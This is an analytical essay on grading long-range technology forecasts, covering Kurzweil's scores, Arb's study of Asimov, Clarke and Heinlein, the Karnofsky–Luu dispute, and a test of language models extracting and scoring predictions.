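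Part of the drop may come from changes in the grading. Armstrong had given the 2009 predictions two extra years to come true, but he asked a different group of volunteers to judge the later predictions against the world as it was in 2019. Accuracy would also be expected to fall if Kurzweil had to guess correctly at each stage what engineers would build and customers would want. If 48% of predictions stay on track through one decade, and 48% of those stay on track through the next, 23% remain. The actual figure of 26% is close, but the two lists contained different statements, so this could be a coincidence. The strong claim of accelerating change suggests that accuracy should fall more slowly, because a forecaster would have a smooth curve to follow.

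The larger panel also let Armstrong measure how much the volunteers agreed. He scored "true" as 1 and "false" as 5, then computed the standard deviation of the ratings for each statement. This is 0 if everyone agrees, 1.4 if the ratings spread evenly over the scale, and 2 if half say "true" and half "false". The average was 0.97. It would have been about 1.46 if the volunteers had ignored the statements and drawn their answers from the overall mix of ratings, so they were clearly responding to something in the statements. But they were far from unanimous. Squaring 0.97 and 1.46 to get variances shows that at least 44% of the variation in the ratings came from people disagreeing about the same statement.

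One reader looked for patterns in the volunteers' disagreement by running a principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of ratings that vary most. The strongest pattern accounted for only 14% of the variation and the next for 11%, so the volunteers apparently did not divide into a generous camp and a strict one.

The volunteers agreed perfectly on five statements, all of which they rated false. Armstrong noted that predictions about virtual reality had badly hurt Kurzweil's results. The failures included predictions that phone calls would routinely have three-dimensional images good enough to fool people about who was in the room, and that a fully convincing simulation of touch would be widely available.

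The best-rated statement, with an average of 1.3, was that the human underclass would continue to be an issue. The prediction that people would try to protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption, while databases stored practically every move they made, was second at 1.4. Armstrong defended the statement about the underclass, arguing that many people in 1999 expected utopian changes. A Slashdot commenter was less impressed and traced it to the Gospel of Mark, where Jesus says that the poor will always be with us. The privacy prediction is more specific and deserves more credit.

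### Whether the graders were fair

A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* suspected that random Less Wrong users would interpret Kurzweil's predictions less generously than he does. The commenter also thought that misunderstandings would lower his score, because a misread prediction is effectively a random claim about the future, and most such claims are false.

Armstrong answered that if Kurzweil meant something other than what he wrote, Kurzweil was at fault for not spelling it out. That seems right for someone deciding how far to rely on the book, but less so for someone testing the theory behind it, who would want to know what Kurzweil meant.

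More generous grading would close only part of the gap. If every "cannot decide" and "weakly false" from the nine volunteers counted as a success, Kurzweil's score would rise to 68%. Reaching 86% would also require reversing about 100 of the 172 verdicts of plain "false". Ambiguous wording can't easily explain that many, since graders who found a statement ambiguous had three milder ratings to choose from.

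The graders also knew whose predictions they were judging. Armstrong thought this was unavoidable, because Kurzweil was well known and the volunteers would come across his name while researching the answers. Several readers disagreed and suggested recruiting through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and discarding anyone who knew Kurzweil's work. Bias was a real risk, since one person who offered to help said beforehand that he considered a later book of Kurzweil's "utterly, comprehensively wrongheaded".

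The graders may have been too kind to Kurzweil as well as too harsh. One reader suggested giving some of them each prediction with its meaning reversed, so that "will be ubiquitous" became "will not be ubiquitous". The reader said people tend to agree with whatever they read in horoscopes. If graders did the same with predictions, the share who accepted a prediction and the share who accepted its opposite would add up to more than 100%. Armstrong called this test a good idea but didn't include it in the final design.

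The commenter who raised the problem of charity thought Kurzweil's best reply would be that the graders had their facts wrong. They might not know that a product existed, or how many people used it. In the pilot, the reader who gave Kurzweil 10–20% had been about to mark one prediction false, and changed the verdict only after following a link in Armstrong's notes to a newspaper article about systems the reader had never heard of.

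One could test for this by showing the graders Kurzweil's evidence and seeing how many changed their minds. A reader asked Armstrong for the graders' reasons to compare them with Kurzweil's, but only about a quarter of the verdicts came with comments, many of them too informal to publish. The objection matters most for predictions that something would exist, and is weaker where Kurzweil wrote "commonly", "routinely" or "ubiquitous". If people who volunteer to grade technology forecasts have never come across a product, that is some evidence that it isn't common.

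### Splitting and dependence

Armstrong split 63 paragraphs into 172 statements, an average of almost three per paragraph. Splitting this finely can change a score a great deal. For example, suppose a forecaster writes ten passages. Five make one claim each, and all of these come true. The other five make four claims each, and all of these fail, perhaps because the last three claims in each passage depend on the first. The forecaster is then right on 5 of 10 passages (50%) but only 5 of 25 claims (20%).

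Splitting passages into claims can also raise a score. If only one of the four claims in each failed passage is false, the passages still fail and the score by passage stays at 50%, but the score by claim is 20 out of 25, or 80%. Kurzweil's critics and defenders could therefore both count honestly and still reach very different scores.

Grading by paragraph and grading by statement gave similar results for 2009. Armstrong found about half of his sampled paragraphs true to some extent, and the nine volunteers found 48% of the decided statements true. But Armstrong gave half-credit to mixed paragraphs, which has much the same effect as splitting them into statements. The reader who required a whole paragraph to be true got 10–20%, and expected Kurzweil would have scored higher if graded sentence by sentence.

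Dependence between predictions causes a separate problem, even when everyone agrees on how to split the text. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out that one could predict the continuation of Moore's law once, or many times over as predictions about laptops, supercomputers and software that needs fast hardware. At the extreme, someone could make a thousand predictions about computer performance in consecutive minutes, and nearly all of them would be right or wrong together. Many of Kurzweil's predictions were far from independent, though they weren't that closely linked. The speed of single processors, for example, stopped keeping pace with the total power of supercomputers.

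Dependence doesn't push the hit rate up or down in any particular direction. It makes the hit rate a less reliable guide to the forecaster's ability. If *n* predictions have an average correlation of *ρ* with one another, they are worth only as much as this number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With 172 statements and a correlation of 0.05, *n*<sub>eff</sub> is 18. For a forecaster who is right about half the time, the margin of error grows from about ±7 percentage points to ±23. Nobody knows the real correlation for Kurzweil's statements, but even a small one would make the difference between his scores for 2009 and 2019 hard to interpret. For example, his failed predictions about virtual reality for 2019 may be one mistake that the graders counted many times.

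### Easy predictions and the missing baseline

Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of the 2013 graders marked the intelligent roads false and the conventional ones true, but thought the second prediction only trivially true. This led to a dispute over whether to count two predictions. Another commenter defended the split, since "A, though B" asserts both A and B, and either can be true alone. A third replied that the remark about local roads only clarified the one about intelligent roads and added almost no information. The third commenter seems right about how people would have read the passage in 1999, because it was already obvious then that most local roads would stay as they were, and the remark was useful only as a limit on the bold claim before it.

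One statement on the 2019 list was hardly a prediction. Kurzweil wrote that by 2019 people would fully recognise that the brain comprises many specialised regions, each with its own pattern of connections between neurons. An unusually large share of the volunteers chose "cannot decide" for it. One reader objected that anatomists had long known this and that Kurzweil had probably included it to lead up to his next sentence. Armstrong replied that he had taken everything phrased as a prediction, trivial or not. This kept his own opinions out of the selection, but it meant that the list included some filler.

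Easy predictions are hard to identify and remove in hindsight. Two commenters on *Assessing Kurzweil* argued over whether China's economic rise had been obvious in 1999. One pointed out that China was already the world's seventh-largest economy, and the fastest-growing of the seven. The other replied that many countries stop growing at middle income, and that Japan had seemed unstoppable too until its economy stalled around 1990. He challenged the first commenter to bet on China's growth over the next decade if such things were so easy to foresee. The first commenter expected growth to continue but wouldn't commit to a rate.

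The sceptic also said that research wouldn't settle the question, because many of the web pages that people read in 1999 have disappeared and commentators who were wrong about China have no reason to keep citing their old articles. Anyone who tries to reconstruct the expectations of the time will therefore overestimate how many people got it right.

Armstrong believed that even a score of 30% was much better than chance, because there are usually more ways for a prediction to be false than true. When a reader asked what the chance rate was, he admitted that his belief was a subjective impression and that he saw no decent way to establish the rate. As evidence, he listed some of the more specific predictions, such as one that people would harvest the idle capacity of computers on the internet to create virtual supercomputers. But specific predictions aren't always difficult, as Armstrong himself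 pointed out when someone suggested measuring each prediction's complexity in bits. He said that "It will rain in Oxford at some point this year" is very complex by that measure but not at all impressive.

Another commenter thought chance was the wrong standard, since any adult knows enough to beat randomly generated claims. The commenter said readers should instead ask whether Kurzweil did better than they would have done. One participant had read the book in high school when it came out and noted in the margins whether he agreed with each prediction. He promised to look for his copy, though his notes would have been an imperfect baseline because it is easier to accept or reject someone else's idea than to come up with it.

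*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) offers a rough comparison. It cites a 2002 review by Albright of technology forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, against less than half in every other field. Most of Kurzweil's predictions were about computers, and his scores were much lower, at 42% and 24%. This may not mean he forecast less well, since it is easier to predict that something will exist than that most people will be using it. But the 1967 figures do suggest that computing was an unusually predictable field, so forecasters in it should be held to a higher standard.

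Without a proper baseline, the gradings can't show how much skill Kurzweil had. One of the 2013 graders argued that the percentage should only be compared with Kurzweil's own figure, not used to decide how far to trust him. That is perhaps too strict, because a 26% hit rate is a good reason not to plan around any single prediction for 2019, however hard the predictions were to make.

### Right but late

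Some of Kurzweil's defenders think he foresaw the right things and only got the dates wrong. In 2017 the economist Arnold Kling went back to the book in *Reality vs. Kurzweil's expectations* and found that most of the predictions for 2009 had come true, but only in the few years before he wrote. Translating telephones were just emerging, and remote medicine was starting to spread. The Kindle e-reader of 2007 was the only clear case Kling could think of where Kurzweil hadn't been too optimistic. He still considered the prediction about dictated text a "really big miss".

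Kling blamed much of the delay on ergonomics and culture. Translation software might work, but people found earbuds and microphones uncomfortable. Engineers could arguably have built roads reserved for self-driving cars, but the public wasn't ready to accept them. If Kling is right, Kurzweil's dates could be consistently too early even if his curves are sound, because he left out the time people take to adopt new technology.

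Armstrong's readers discussed two versions of the idea in 2020. Either everything arrives ten years late, or everything takes twice as long as Kurzweil thought. Counting from 1999, these lead to very different dates:

| Kurzweil's date | Ten years late | Twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2019 | 2019 |
| 2019 | 2029 | 2039 |
| 2029 (human-level AI) | 2039 | 2059 |
| 2045 (the Singularity) | 2055 | 2091 |

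The forecasts for 2009 would come true in 2019 if everything came ten years late, and also if everything took twice as long, so their arrival date can't distinguish the two ideas. But the volunteers' grades count against a uniform ten-year delay, under which none of the changes that Kurzweil expected between 1999 and 2009 would have happened by 2009. The nine volunteers gave him 42%, and it is unlikely that all of it was for statements that things would stay the same. The idea that everything takes twice as long fits better, since some of the changes would then have arrived by 2011. One reader also favored it, giving it a 25% chance against 15% for the ten-year delay.

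That left 60% for neither. Armstrong expected no consistent pattern, only a mixture of predictions that were right, premature or wrong. The details support him. Gwern observed that speech recognition, live captions and machine translation had become good only in the few years before 2020. Speech recognition had been a conspicuous failure among Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, so that prediction was premature. Kurzweil had also predicted that chips would use carbon nanotubes, but manufacturers had stayed with silicon and weren't close to switching, so a longer deadline wouldn't help. One commenter recalled that in the 1980s Kurzweil had expected a computer to beat the best human chess player by 1998, which happened in 1997.

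Kling thought that about half of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 would come true between 2025 and 2030, and the rest later. But as one of his readers complained, he didn't say which predictions belonged to which half, so nobody will be able to check his estimate properly.

Armstrong suggested grading the 2019 predictions again in 2029 and 2039. If Kurzweil was ten years early, most of the 105 statements should be true by 2029. If everything takes twice as long as he predicted, the world of 2029 will be only halfway between his forecasts for 2009 and 2019, and most of the statements won't be true until 2039. If many are still false in 2039, he was wrong about more than the timing.

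A higher score in 2029 won't be enough to vindicate Kurzweil. As Armstrong noted, many of the statements will stay true once they become true, so the total should rise under almost any theory in which technology keeps improving. It can also rise for reasons unrelated to Kurzweil's curves. He predicted that most meetings, and most contact between teachers and students, would take place at a distance. One reader judged that both predictions were false in 2019 and became true in 2020 because of the pandemic. The technology had been available for about ten years, but until then most people hadn't wanted to use it that way. The regrading would be a fair test only if someone said before 2029 what score each version of the idea implies and which of the 105 statements should still be false.

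## Scoring other futurists, and the dispute over the result

Kurzweil is one forecaster, and an unusually bold one, so his score is a poor guide to how well thoughtful people predict technology in general. As a challenge to anyone with a theory about the distant future, the economist Tyler Cowen asked how good past thinkers were at prediction, if one doesn't just pick those who became famous for getting some big things right.

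Holden Karnofsky tried to answer it in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation, and had argued that advanced AI could make this century the most important in human history. Sceptics often told him that they didn't need to find a flaw in his argument, because people are hopeless at predicting the long run.

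Karnofsky wanted forecasters who had thought about technology but didn't owe their fame to accurate forecasts. He vaguely remembered the phrase "Big Three" of science fiction, searched for it, and took the names that came up: Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He asked Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research, a small consultancy, to find and grade the predictions in the three writers' non-fiction.

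Some of Karnofsky's readers doubted that this got rid of the selection problem. One suggested that writers whose imagined futures soon looked ridiculous would never have become classics. Another recalled that Asimov was also a well-known futurologist, often invited onto television to talk about the future. Both points are plausible, but a storyteller's reputation depends much less on accuracy than a futurist's does.

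### How Arb graded the Big Three

Arb gathered 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three men's non-fiction. The team searched the text for wording typical of predictions, reviewed the results by hand, and discarded anything unrelated to technology. With help from paid contractors, they then marked each prediction right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss".

They also did something that Armstrong had avoided, and rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 to 5:

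1. People already generally knew it.
2. Experts agreed on it.
3. It was speculative but followed an existing trend.
4. It went beyond the trend, or was oddly detailed.
5. It was "prescient", with no trend to go on.

Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. If an author's dated predictions were for 40 years ahead on average, for instance, an undated remark from 1950 would be due in 1990. Because the author didn't set that deadline, Arb's totals are weaker evidence about timing than the gradings of Kurzweil, who gave specific years for his predictions.

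The table covers predictions made at least 30 years in advance. "Difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5, and the hit rate excludes ambiguous cases.

| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov, all | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% |
| Asimov, difficult | 10 | 11 | 7 | 48% |
| Clarke, all | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% |
| Clarke, difficult | 14 | 10 | 4 | 58% |
| Heinlein, all | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% |
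| Heinlein, difficult | 1 | 16 | 1 | 6% |

Heinlein's low total comes entirely from his difficult predictions. Without them, his hit rate is 42%, the same as Asimov's and close to Clarke's 45%. He got 1 of the 17 difficult ones right. If each had an independent 50% chance of being right, a result that bad would occur about once in 7,000 tries. By contrast, the gap between Asimov and Clarke on difficult predictions is not meaningful, because each figure rests on fewer than 25 resolved cases and has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

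Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on difficult predictions than on the rest, which is odd because predictions that depart from what informed people expect should, on average, fail more often. The result could be due to chance or to the difficulty scale. The graders were guessing in 2022 what had seemed obvious in 1950 or 1964, and it is hard to call a prediction "prescient" without knowing that it came true. If they tended to rate correct predictions as more difficult than equally daring wrong ones, the hit rate on difficult predictions is too high.

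Karnofsky disagreed with one of these ratings. In 1964 Clarke predicted that satellites would let people contact their friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where those friends were, and do business from Tahiti as easily as from London. Arb first put this prediction in the difficult group, then lowered its rating to 3. Karnofsky thought it was more impressive than any of Clarke's correct predictions that kept a 4.

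The strictest group contained only difficult predictions, with definite dates, about what technology could do. Asimov got 5 of 6 right, Clarke 6 of 11 and Heinlein 0 of 1. In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though people would be planning a crewed expedition. He also foresaw telephone screens for reading documents and passages from books. His one miss was the claim that even ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the surface. These are the best cases in the study, but they number only 18 across three authors.

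Heinlein's record illustrates another problem with counting. He predicted that we would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold. This impressed Karnofsky until he found another text in which Heinlein predicted that medicine would conquer colds, cancer and tooth decay. Anyone who predicts both outcomes will get one right and one wrong. Several of Heinlein's other successes were predictions that something probably impossible, such as time travel, would not happen.

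Arb published its data and offered to pay readers for each error they found. One reader objected to the grading of Heinlein's forecast that a single electronic "brain" would control all aircraft over a continent. Arb had marked it right, partly because planes have autopilots. The data collector agreed that the grade was a mistake and changed it to "ambiguous", though the reader thought the forecast was clearly wrong. They could not agree on what Heinlein meant by saying that interplanetary travel was waiting at your front door, cash on delivery. The collector thought he meant cheap commercial flights, while the reader thought he meant that the technology would be available to any government willing to pay.

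### Karnofsky's argument from the record

Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, concluded that the three writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky read the numbers similarly. He found Asimov quite impressive, Clarke harder to judge but solid, and Heinlein "pretty unserious and inaccurate". He called the overall record "fine", but admitted that this was a judgement call because he had no benchmark for a good score.

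Karnofsky then compared the Big Three novelists with people who forecast transformative AI. The novelists mostly seemed to be guessing off the cuff, with no probabilities and little reasoning. The AI forecasters can draw on surveys of hundreds of researchers and on reports that took thousands of hours to write, and many of them have practised calibration. He concluded that their forecasts should be better, but thought his case would hold even if they were only as good as the novelists'.

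If we can't tell whether forecasts about AI resemble Asimov's difficult predictions or Heinlein's, we can average their success rates, 48% and 6%, to get 27%. That is a high probability for something that could transform the world, and it is enough to answer sceptics who would dismiss every long-range forecast without reading it.

It treats the forecast about AI as typical of Arb's list, so it is not a good estimate of the probability itself. One reader pointed out that machines doing science much faster than people, or human minds running on computers, would be far bigger changes than anything in Karnofsky's examples. The nearest match in the data may be space settlement, the subject of many of Heinlein's wildest failed predictions.

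Another reader questioned whether more effort means more accuracy, and expected reports from think tanks and consultancies to do somewhat worse than the Big Three because their authors want to look respectable. The reader cited an Open Philanthropy report on nanotechnology that opened with an official government definition, although its reasoning relied on an intuitive idea of the subject. Karnofsky might reply that novelists' incentive to entertain is no better. The one well-studied case of professional long-range forecasting doesn't clearly favour either side.

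### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Herman Kahn became known as a nuclear strategist in the 1950s and co-founded the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, in 1961. In 1967 he and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, a book based on five years of the institute's work, which became a founding text of professional futurism. It lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century.

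Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade the list independently. According to Muehlhauser's (2017) review for Open Philanthropy, they rated each innovation 1 ("Bingo"), 2 ("Okay"), 3 ("Not Yet"), 4 ("Oops") or 5 ("What?"). About 45% of the innovations had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as a success.

Under this rule, a forecast would fail if seven experts said "Okay" and the eighth said "Not Yet", because the average would be 2.125. Each doubter had to be offset by someone who thought the prediction remarkable. Kahn and Wiener might well have scored above 50% under a majority vote.

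The forecasts that the experts rated highest included pervasive business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. They rated human hibernation lasting months or years lowest, followed by mining and excavation with nuclear explosives. The forecasts about computing and communication did much better than the rest. By 1967 the underlying technologies were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable, and Albright credits these sustained trends with making accurate long-range forecasts possible. This matters for Kurzweil because it supports part of the strong claim of accelerating change, that forecasters can use smooth curves where they exist.

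Kahn and Wiener also indicated roughly how confident they were. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion that it had a "great likelihood" of arriving, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser considered two readings, that they expected 90–95 of the 100 innovations to arrive, or that they thought 90–95 of them each had a great likelihood of arriving, which might mean a probability anywhere from 65% to 90%.

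He chose the first reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which the authors described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If every item on the main list was more likely than every item on this one, each main-list item had a probability above 83%. This inference is a little too strong, since authors who gave such rough odds may not have kept the lists strictly apart, but they were overconfident even on the milder reading.

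With 45% of the predictions correct, assigning each one 90% confidence gives a Brier score of 0.45, and assigning 75% gives 0.34. Lower scores are better, and assigning 50% to every prediction gives 0.25, so using the list as a source of probabilities was worse than ignoring it.

Karnofsky drew a different lesson, arguing that past futurists could foresee some things but were bad at expressing uncertainty. He noticed that people often get 40–50% of their interesting predictions right but sound certain about all of them. This distinction is reasonable for someone looking for ideas about what could happen. It helps less with deciding what to do, because the reader has to know how much to discount the forecaster's confidence, and usually learns that only after the outcomes are known.

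### Luu's futurists

Luu came to a much more negative conclusion later in 2022. He had been reading predictions about the problems humanity will face in the next 10 to 50 years and wanted to know which methods of prediction had worked in the past. To avoid picking his own examples, he used Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists.

He could give a meaningful percentage to only three of the futurists. Kurzweil got 4 out of 59 right, or 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% for roughly the first half of his 1997 book *Visions*, or 6% if a half-right prediction counts as correct. Patrick Dixon, a business speaker, got 8 out of 79, or 10%, for the opening chapters of *Futurewise* (1998). The others had mostly written too vaguely to grade, as John Naisbitt and Alvin Toffler had, or about dates too far in the future, as Jacque Fresco and Gerard O'Neill had.

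Luu blamed the failures on habits most of these writers shared. They applied one or two big ideas to everything, knew their subjects only at the level of "cocktail party" conversation, and didn't study their own mistakes. Dixon, for example, correctly expected phone lines to get cheaper but wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005. Toffler often called a trend unstoppable shortly before it stopped.

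For contrast, Luu looked at people whose predictions he remembered as good. He gave the programmer Steve Yegge 4.5 out of 9 for a list of predictions written in 2004. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his resolved bets, mostly by betting against other people's rash claims. Memos by Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives in the 1990s were too loosely dated to score, but Luu found their predictions about the internet uncannily accurate. He concluded that the better forecasters did well because they knew their subjects deeply.

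That may be true, but his comparison can't establish it. Luu acknowledged that he had chosen the successful group from memory, which invites survivorship bias because other experts with equally deep knowledge may have been wrong and forgotten. He mentions one such expert, Steve Ballmer, also of Microsoft, who had excellent information but said the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant market share. The predictions also differ in how far ahead they look. Yegge was mostly looking 5 to 10 years ahead, and Caplan's method can never predict a big change until most people already expect it.

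### Luu against Karnofsky

In an appendix, Luu accused Karnofsky of "rounding up" in the same way as the futurists. He first objected to the treatment of near misses, because he thought a near miss was still a miss. Arb had put them in the same category as ambiguous predictions, and Karnofsky left that category out when he calculated the hit rates. Counting the whole category as wrong, which is harsher than Luu proposed, lowers the overall rates to 35% for Asimov, 40% for Clarke and 28% for Heinlein. The three novelists still score well above the futurists Luu had assessed, as he conceded.

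Luu's second and more serious criticism is that Arb had marked some passages "unambiguously right" that weren't predictions at all. One was a string of questions about what computers might do to professional sport. Another was a claim that computers "may well" foster human creativity, which is compatible with any outcome. Others were only expectations that a trend such as pollution would become more noticeable. Such passages can hardly ever turn out wrong, so they inflate the hit rate, and nobody has counted them. Karnofsky's comparison with modern AI forecasts, which name a year and a probability, is therefore less reliable than his percentages make it look.

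Luu also disputed the evidence on Kurzweil. Karnofsky had cited the volunteers' gradings and placed Kurzweil between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu objected that adding up verdicts from people who skipped statements produces a meaningless number. He preferred to average the ratings for each statement. By that method, 3 of the 105 predictions for 2019 (about 3%) round to "true", whereas 12% of the individual verdicts were "true".

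This objection is mostly mistaken. Most of the volunteers for 2019 graded every statement, and they supplied 82% of the verdicts, so skipping can't have changed the totals much. Averaging also introduces a bias, because one or two dissenters pull a statement's score away from either end of the scale. By Luu's count, only 32 statements (30% of the list) average 4.5 or more and round to "false", although 52% of individual verdicts were "false". Anyone who accepts his figure of 3% for the statements that came true should also accept that fewer than a third were clearly wrong.

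Luu also distrusted the graders. He argued that the most popular comments on sites such as Less Wrong are often obviously wrong, so he saw no reason to trust the site's readers to judge Kurzweil. He cited a comment saying that cars rarely have six doors because doors are expensive. *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, a reply posted on Less Wrong that September, pointed out that Armstrong's graders were not a random sample of the people who write such comments. A reader found the car-door comment, which had five upvotes, and agreed that Luu had good arguments against it but didn't think it was as silly as he claimed. The reply also argued against deferring to aggregate scores, though for different reasons from Luu's.

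Luu's larger target was longtermism, the view that the long-run future should weigh heavily in what we do now. He argued that its forecasters repeat Kurzweil's error. Karnofsky relied on a report known as Bio Anchors, which uses biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI. He summarized the report as giving such an AI a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Luu said the result depends heavily on how much cheaper computation becomes after 2025, an input chosen by someone who was not an expert on chips. He noted that the probability ranges from 34% if the price stops falling to 88% if computation is free and unlimited. He considered the 34% too high and the 88% too low.

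Luu thought a plain guess of 80% would be more honest than the same number from a model that relies on a guess. He seems right about how much confidence the output deserves. But the guess is at least visible in a model, which is how Luu could find it and object to it. His argument also doesn't show that the estimate is too high, since an arbitrary input can be wrong in either direction.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, where many longtermists post, one commenter thought that other people's failures should hardly affect how one reads a careful report, because readers who know enough about a subject to tell good reasoning from bad can judge the report directly. But Kurzweil's admirers also felt able to judge his reasoning. A second commenter agreed that Bio Anchors handled uncertainty badly but defended putting numbers on things one knows little about. Spreading probability evenly over the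 possibilities is a forecasting strategy, and political experts have struggled to beat it over periods of ten years or more.

Karnofsky and Luu disagree less about the facts than about what to conclude from them. Both found that futurists had been overconfident, and neither found one who was reliable. Karnofsky asks only whether the record is good enough to make long-range forecasts worth considering, whereas Luu asks whether anyone should rely on them. A 40% hit rate on loosely worded predictions could meet Karnofsky's standard but not Luu's.

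### One forecaster, four scores

Kurzweil's predictions show how much a score depends on the method. Four gradings have put him at 86%, 42%, 30% and 7%.

| Score | Grader | What they graded | What counted as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | Kurzweil | 147 predictions for 2009, which he divided up himself | Correct, or likely to be so soon |
| 42% | Nine volunteers | 172 statements for 2009 | True or weakly true by 2011 |
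| 30% | Youtopia volunteers | The same statements, except one | True or weakly true |
| 7% | Luu | 59 items from Wikipedia, most of them for 2019 | Every part true as written |

The scores differ partly because the lists of predictions differ. Luu's list stands apart from the others because most of its items concern 2019, for which even the lenient volunteers gave Kurzweil only 24%. It also consists of Wikipedia's paraphrases rather than Kurzweil's own sentences, so a grader can't take account of qualifications that Wikipedia left out. Luu had a good reason for using it, since Kurzweil's business partner had cited the same list in support of the 86%.

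How a grader divides predictions into items matters even more. One item on Luu's list has people using computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marked it false because only the last was true. Armstrong would have split some sentences like this into separate statements. If an item has three independent parts, each with a 42% chance of being right, all three will be right only 7% of the time (0.42³ ≈ 0.07). The parts of a real prediction tend to succeed or fail together, so the true effect would be smaller. Even so, two graders who agree about every fact could score the same predictions at 42% and close to 7%.

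The scores also depend on how strictly predictions are graded. For 2019, the volunteers' score falls from 24% to 12% if only a plain "true" counts. The lower score is within the range of error for Luu's figure, because 4 successes out of 59 are compatible with an underlying rate of up to about 16%, even if the items are independent. His result therefore contradicts the volunteers' much less than it first appears to. Kurzweil graded himself more leniently, taking credit for predictions that hadn't come true yet.

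The remaining source of disagreement is the graders themselves. The two groups of volunteers judged almost the same statements on the same scale, but their results were 12 points apart. Karnofsky's readers had a similar argument about a set of French postcards from around 1900 that imagined life in the year 2000. One reader called nearly all of them comically bad. Another said that more than half were accurate if judged by what the machines did rather than how they looked.

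The volunteers' 42% is probably the best single answer for 2009, because the graders had no stake in the result and assessed the statements in random order. Luu's 7% is a better guide to how far a whole paragraph of Kurzweil can be trusted as a description of the future. The 86% is the only one of the four figures that no one besides its author has come close to reproducing. Luu also noticed that Kurzweil's successes were mostly dull, such as the absence of a global economic collapse, or the wide use of cochlear implants, which had been spreading steadily since before the book appeared. If so, the boldness of Kurzweil's other predictions doesn't excuse his low score, since the predictions that came true were mostly not the bold ones.

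### Why old forecasts are hard to learn from

Before Karnofsky commissioned the Arb study, Open Philanthropy had looked for a better answer to Cowen's question. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, searched for studies that had graded large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He found a few, and paid the researchers who ran one of the most transparent studies to do a follow-up. His main finding was that it is hard to learn much of value from any of these studies.

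Vague wording was the most common obstacle to scoring. In 1964 forecasters expected a central data store with "wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet fulfilled this, but the decade depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is precise enough to check easily. Even a precise forecast can be hard to score. A 1967 forecast put the US population aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million, but one of the two available sources counted only those aged 15 and over, and the two sources disagreed substantially.

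The forecasters had also seldom stated their confidence, and many had little reason to care about accuracy because nobody planned to check. When one method did better than another, the studies weren't designed to show why. This problem also affects Luu's explanation of his futurists' errors, because the experts and generalists in his sample differed in much besides their depth of knowledge.

The most serious problem for the dispute between Luu and Karnofsky is that hardly any study had a usable baseline. The psychologist Philip Tetlock built one into his studies of political experts by giving every question a complete set of answers, such as whether a country's borders would expand, contract or stay the same. A "dart-throwing chimp" would be right a third of the time on that question, so Tetlock knew what score the experts had to beat. Predictions like Asimov's about reading books on a telephone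 have no natural list of alternatives, so nobody can set a baseline for them in this way. One of Karnofsky's readers suggested going back to the sceptics of the time instead and checking how often they were right, and for the right reasons.

Muehlhauser looked up the scores published by Tetlock, whom people often cite as proof that forecasting fails beyond five years. He found that accuracy declined toward chance, but by less than he had assumed. When Tetlock published the scores in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due and none of the 25-year ones. The forecasts were also about elections, growth rates and defence budgets, which don't follow anything like the curve for computing power.

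A commenter in *How feasible is long range forecasting*, a Less Wrong discussion of the survey, was puzzled that people keep asking for a yes-or-no answer, since long-range forecasting is trivially possible for some questions and trivially impossible for others. The gap between computing and other fields in Kahn and Wiener's results supports this. According to *Futurism's Track Record*, an earlier Less Wrong post, futurists are often too optimistic about dates and show little ability to predict a technology's social effects or which working prototypes will become popular products.

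### Grading by language model

Studies like Arb's are rare partly because they are tedious. Arb's took about eight person-weeks, five of them spent collecting texts, according to *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* by Jonny Spicer, who worked at Sage, an organisation that builds forecasting tools. Spicer tested whether language models could do the other two tasks, finding predictions and scoring them.

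Spicer used a newspaper article by Asimov whose predictions Arb had already scored. Across runs, OpenAI's GPT-4o found from 6 to 17 predictions in the article. A later model, o1, was steadier, finding 12 to 17. In a representative run, o1 produced 15 predictions, which together matched 10 of Arb's 14. Two of the four it missed were about birth rates, and Spicer suspected that it hadn't classified them as technological. The other two were about space, and it had probably merged them with similar predictions. It gave the same score as Arb on 7 of the 10 matches.

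This was a promising result for a simple prompt and models that are long out of date, but it comes from a single article and measures agreement with Arb, not accuracy. The model tended to be harsher than Arb's graders, and Spicer adjusted the prompt to bring its scores closer to theirs. Some of that harshness may have been justified, since Luu gave examples of questions that Arb had marked as correct predictions. The model also merged predictions differently from one run to the next, so the problem of deciding what counts as a single prediction remained.

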